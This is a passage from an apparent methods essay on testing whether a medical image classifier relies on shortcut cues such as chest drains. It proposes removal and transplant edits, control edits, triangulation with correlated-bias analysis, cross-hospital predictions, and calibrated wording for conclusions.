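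Heatmaps are left out because they don't test reliance. Removal and transplant rule out companion features only if the edit leaves those features unchanged, so a box over the drain must not cover the second tube. The entry on companion features stays open for generative edits because a generator asked to remove one tube may remove both.

The auditor needs to test the model on both unedited and edited X-rays, because more images can't make up for the differences between patients in the unedited ones or the artificial parts of the edited ones.

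### A minimum set

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they can't run a decisive experiment. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, describe combining approaches whose main biases are unrelated. They ask researchers to compare at least two approaches to the same causal question, state the main biases of each and, where possible, predict their direction. Agreement between the approaches is most convincing when their biases would push the results in opposite directions.

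Applied to natural cues, this suggests a minimum of three results before anyone says that a model relies on a cue:

1. A removal test on many inputs, in which removing the cue has a larger effect than the control edits.
2. A transplant test on many inputs, in which adding the cue has a larger effect than adding an unrelated object.
3. A stratified comparison of unedited inputs, with a gap in the expected direction after matching on the likeliest companions.

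Both edits should also move the score in the direction the auditor wrote down beforehand. No source sets out this list, so it too is a proposal. The closest published rule is the paired test in *UNMASK*, which requires neither a transplant nor a control edit.

The number of inputs needed depends on how much the individual effects vary. For an interval of $\pm h$ around the average, the auditor needs about $(1.96\,s/h)^2$ inputs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the net effects. With $s=0.20$ and $h=0.04$, that is about 96 inputs.

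The reason to insist on both edits is that most single flaws can't imitate both. The table gives the change in the pneumothorax score that each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Drain covered, pneumothorax | Drain added, no pneumothorax | Drain covered, no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on drains | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Odd pictures look healthy to the model | Falls | Falls | Falls |
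| Odd pictures look diseased to the model | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Covering the drain hides the lung's edge | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Any edit destroys evidence and makes the model less certain | Falls | Rises | Rises |

A model that becomes less certain after any edit gives the same results in the first two columns as a model that relies on the shortcut, which is the weakness of the marker swap. The last column distinguishes the two explanations, so the removal test should include patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax. Two flaws together could still produce the whole pattern, so the control edits are still needed. Lawlor and colleagues make a similar point about negative controls, which are comparisons where no true effect should appear. Any effect that does appear indicates how much bias to expect in the main result.

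Some transplants need less support. In the experiment with surgical ink on real skin, the picture contained almost no editing artefact to control for.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance instead of collecting whatever results exist afterwards. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, warns that a team running every test itself may see what it expects or report only the results that agree. An auditor can reduce this risk by having someone else run one of the edits and reporting every test in the original plan.

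### Two edits with the same flaw

Suppose an auditor covers drains with grey boxes, then repeats the test with inpainting, and the pneumothorax score falls both times. If the drain lies across the edge of the collapsed lung, both edits also hide that edge, so the two results are not independent evidence that the model relies on the drain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each edit gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the model relies on drains and 0.2 if it doesn't. One positive result is then 4.5 times as likely if the model relies on drains than if it doesn't. If the two edits' errors are independent, two positive results are $4.5^2$, or about 20, times as likely.

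Now suppose that three quarters of the false positives come from the hidden lung edge. There is a 0.15 chance that this flaw makes both edits positive. Otherwise each has a 0.059 chance of a false positive for its own reasons, which keeps the total for each edit at 0.2. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.15+0.85\times0.059^2}\approx5.3$$

An auditor who started out 50% confident that the model relies on the shortcut would be 82% confident after one positive result and 95% after two independent ones, but only 84% after two that share this flaw.

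Lawlor and colleagues give a medical example. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some variants of the gene for that enzyme also lower cholesterol. A statin trial and a study of these variants may not be independent evidence that cholesterol causes heart disease, because if blocking the enzyme also affects the heart in some other way, both studies will be wrong in the same direction. The researchers therefore advise against combining the two, and suggest using genetic variants that act by a different route.

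The grey box and the inpainting leave different traces, so if both tests agree, the model is less likely to be reacting to grey rectangles. Their agreement adds almost no evidence against the possibility that it is reacting to the lung edge being hidden. Whether two tests count as independent therefore depends on the rival explanation, and the auditor should consider each rival separately.

Tests that use the same data can also share its flaws. Wolters notes that wrongly recorded outcomes can bias several methods in the same direction. If the auditor labels a feeding tube as a drain, the error will affect the stratified comparison, the removal test and the choice of drains for the transplant.

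### When an edit predicts the gap

So far, the tests have only had to agree on the direction of the effect. Agreement on its size is stronger evidence, because an artefact is unlikely to produce the right number.

Plumb and colleagues sort pictures into four groups by whether the main object and the cue are present, and treat each edit as moving a picture from one group to another. Covering the drain in the X-ray of a patient with a pneumothorax moves the X-ray into the group with a pneumothorax and no drain. Real X-rays in that group, matched on severity, show what the model should do with the edited ones.

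Suppose that covering drains lowers sensitivity by 15 percentage points, with an interval of 11 to 19, after subtracting the effect of control edits. Suppose also that among real patients matched on severity, sensitivity is 16 points lower in those without a drain. If an artefact were equally likely to produce any effect from 0 to 50 points, the chance of that effect being within 4 points of the 16-point gap would be only about one in six.

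A mismatch is also informative. In the tennis photographs, it suggested that the grey boxes had caused damage, and in the study of coloured patches, it suggested that the lesions differed in other ways.

Predicting the gaps at several hospitals is better still. If half the pneumothorax cases at the home hospital have a drain, the 15-point effect implies that sensitivity will fall by 1.5 points at a hospital where 40% have one, by 4.5 points where 20% do and by 6 points where 10% do. An editing artefact at the home hospital would give no reason to expect this pattern, because it is unrelated to how often other hospitals insert drains. Detecting falls this small requires many hundreds of cases per hospital, and the auditor must also allow for differences in severity and scanners.

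*From Training to Deployment* (2026) develops a related method that measures how sensitive a model is to each feature in several environments and looks for features whose effect varies between them. Under a simple linear model, this identifies the spurious features exactly, but only if the environments differ mainly in those features. Hospitals usually don't meet this condition because their patients differ too.

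The estimates being compared also have to be precise. Wolters points out that random error makes it harder to tell whether two results truly differ. For example, an edit effect of 15 points with an interval of 1 to 29 would be consistent with any gap in that range.

### When the tests disagree

An auditor may find that adding drains raises the pneumothorax score but removing them doesn't change it. The most likely reason is that other cues in the image make the drain redundant, but the removal may also have left part of the drain visible, or the model may be reacting to the pasting.

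The two tests also involve different patients, so their results needn't match. Lawlor and colleagues describe three kinds of study that all linked lower blood pressure to less heart disease, but with different estimates of how much less. Drug trials, which lasted 4.6 years on average, gave the smallest effect, and genetic comparisons, which reflect lifelong exposure, gave the largest. The known biases would have exaggerated the effect in the trials, so they couldn't explain this order, but the length of exposure could.

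The auditor can separate redundancy from artefacts by running both edits on images of patients without a pneumothorax, removing drains from those who have them and adding drains to similar patients who don't. If removal lowers the score and addition raises it, both by more than the control edits do, the model can use drains even though it didn't need them in patients with an obvious pneumothorax. If removal still changes nothing after someone has checked that the drains are gone, the transplant result is probably an artefact.

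Both edits may show an effect while the real data show no gap. The auditor should first check whether these results conflict. If the edits predict a gap of 15 points and the observed gap is 2, with an interval of −15 to 19, the real data are too few to contradict the edits. With an interval of −4 to 8, which excludes 15, the results do conflict. Either other differences between the patients cancel most of the effect, as when drained patients have smaller pneumothoraces, or the edits exaggerate it.

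If the gap appears after matching on severity, the edits were probably right. If it doesn't, and nothing else likely to accompany a drain explains the missing gap, she should conclude only that the model responds to drains in edited pictures. She should also look at scores and at AUROCs between groups, since AUROCs within each group can hide the effect.

If a model does worse at another hospital but editing the drain has no effect, the drop probably has another cause, such as a different scanner or a different cue. In the COVID-19 audit, shoulder position or contrast could have explained part of the external drop even if marker swaps had done nothing in hundreds of pairs. But the edits may also have been too weak to reveal reliance on the drain. To check, the auditor can train a second model on data in which drains almost perfectly predict pneumothorax, confirm on unedited X-rays that it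 follows the drain, and give it the same edited X-rays. If its score doesn't change either, the edits don't work, and the first model's null result isn't evidence against reliance.

Wolters argues that disagreement between methods can reveal real variation and shouldn't be treated as a nuisance. This holds here too if the auditor reports the conflict instead of averaging the results, because an average of a zero removal effect and a large transplant effect describes neither group of patients.

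### Wording the conclusion

The wording should name the inputs, the size of the effect and whatever the tests left open. These formulations are also proposals:

| Evidence | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| The cue is more common in one class | "A model could learn to use drains from these data." |
| Heatmaps highlight the cue | "Drains are a candidate shortcut." |
| Gap in unedited inputs | "The model gives higher scores to patients with a drain. Drains, or something that accompanies them, may be the cause." |
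| Larger drop at a site chosen for its weaker association than at a control site | "The drop is consistent with reliance on drains or on something that varies with them." |
| Edits on a few inputs | "Swapping the markers changed the score in this pair of X-rays." |
| One kind of edit on many inputs, with controls | "Covering drains lowers the score in these patients. The edit may also hide part of the disease." |
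| The minimum set | "The model relies on drains in X-rays like these. Removing one lowers the predicted probability by 0.22 on average (0.18 to 0.26)." |
| The minimum set, and the edit effect matches the real gap | "Reliance on drains explains about 15 of the 16 points between matched patients with and without one." |

A cue that a model relies on may still be acceptable. DeGrave told the Allen School that a system might recognise an elderly patient and infer a higher risk of COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but a doctor would not expect it or be able to see it. Whether a cue is acceptable depends on what the model is for, and the auditor should argue that separately from whether the model uses it.

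A non-significant result isn't enough to show that a model does not rely on a cue, since a test with only ten X-rays would almost always produce one. The auditor should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, say 0.2 in log-odds in either direction. Intervals for the net effect of −0.05 to 0.08 for removal and −0.03 to 0.10 for transplant would then support the claim of no reliance, because both lie well inside that limit.

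She also has to rule out several ways her tests could miss reliance. Large individual changes could cancel out, so she should report their spread and compare it with the spread after control edits. A backup cue could keep the score from falling, so she should also remove the likely backups. Finally, the same edits must reveal reliance in the model she trained to use drains.

If all of this holds, she can write: "In X-rays like these, we found no average effect of drains as large as 0.2 in log-odds, and our edits could have detected one." She can also limit how often drains change the diagnosis. If editing the drain changes the diagnosis in none of 300 independent X-rays, the 95% upper limit for the share it would change is about 3/300, or 1%. The model could still rely on drains in rare kinds of patient, and the result may not hold at a hospital whose drains or X-rays look different.
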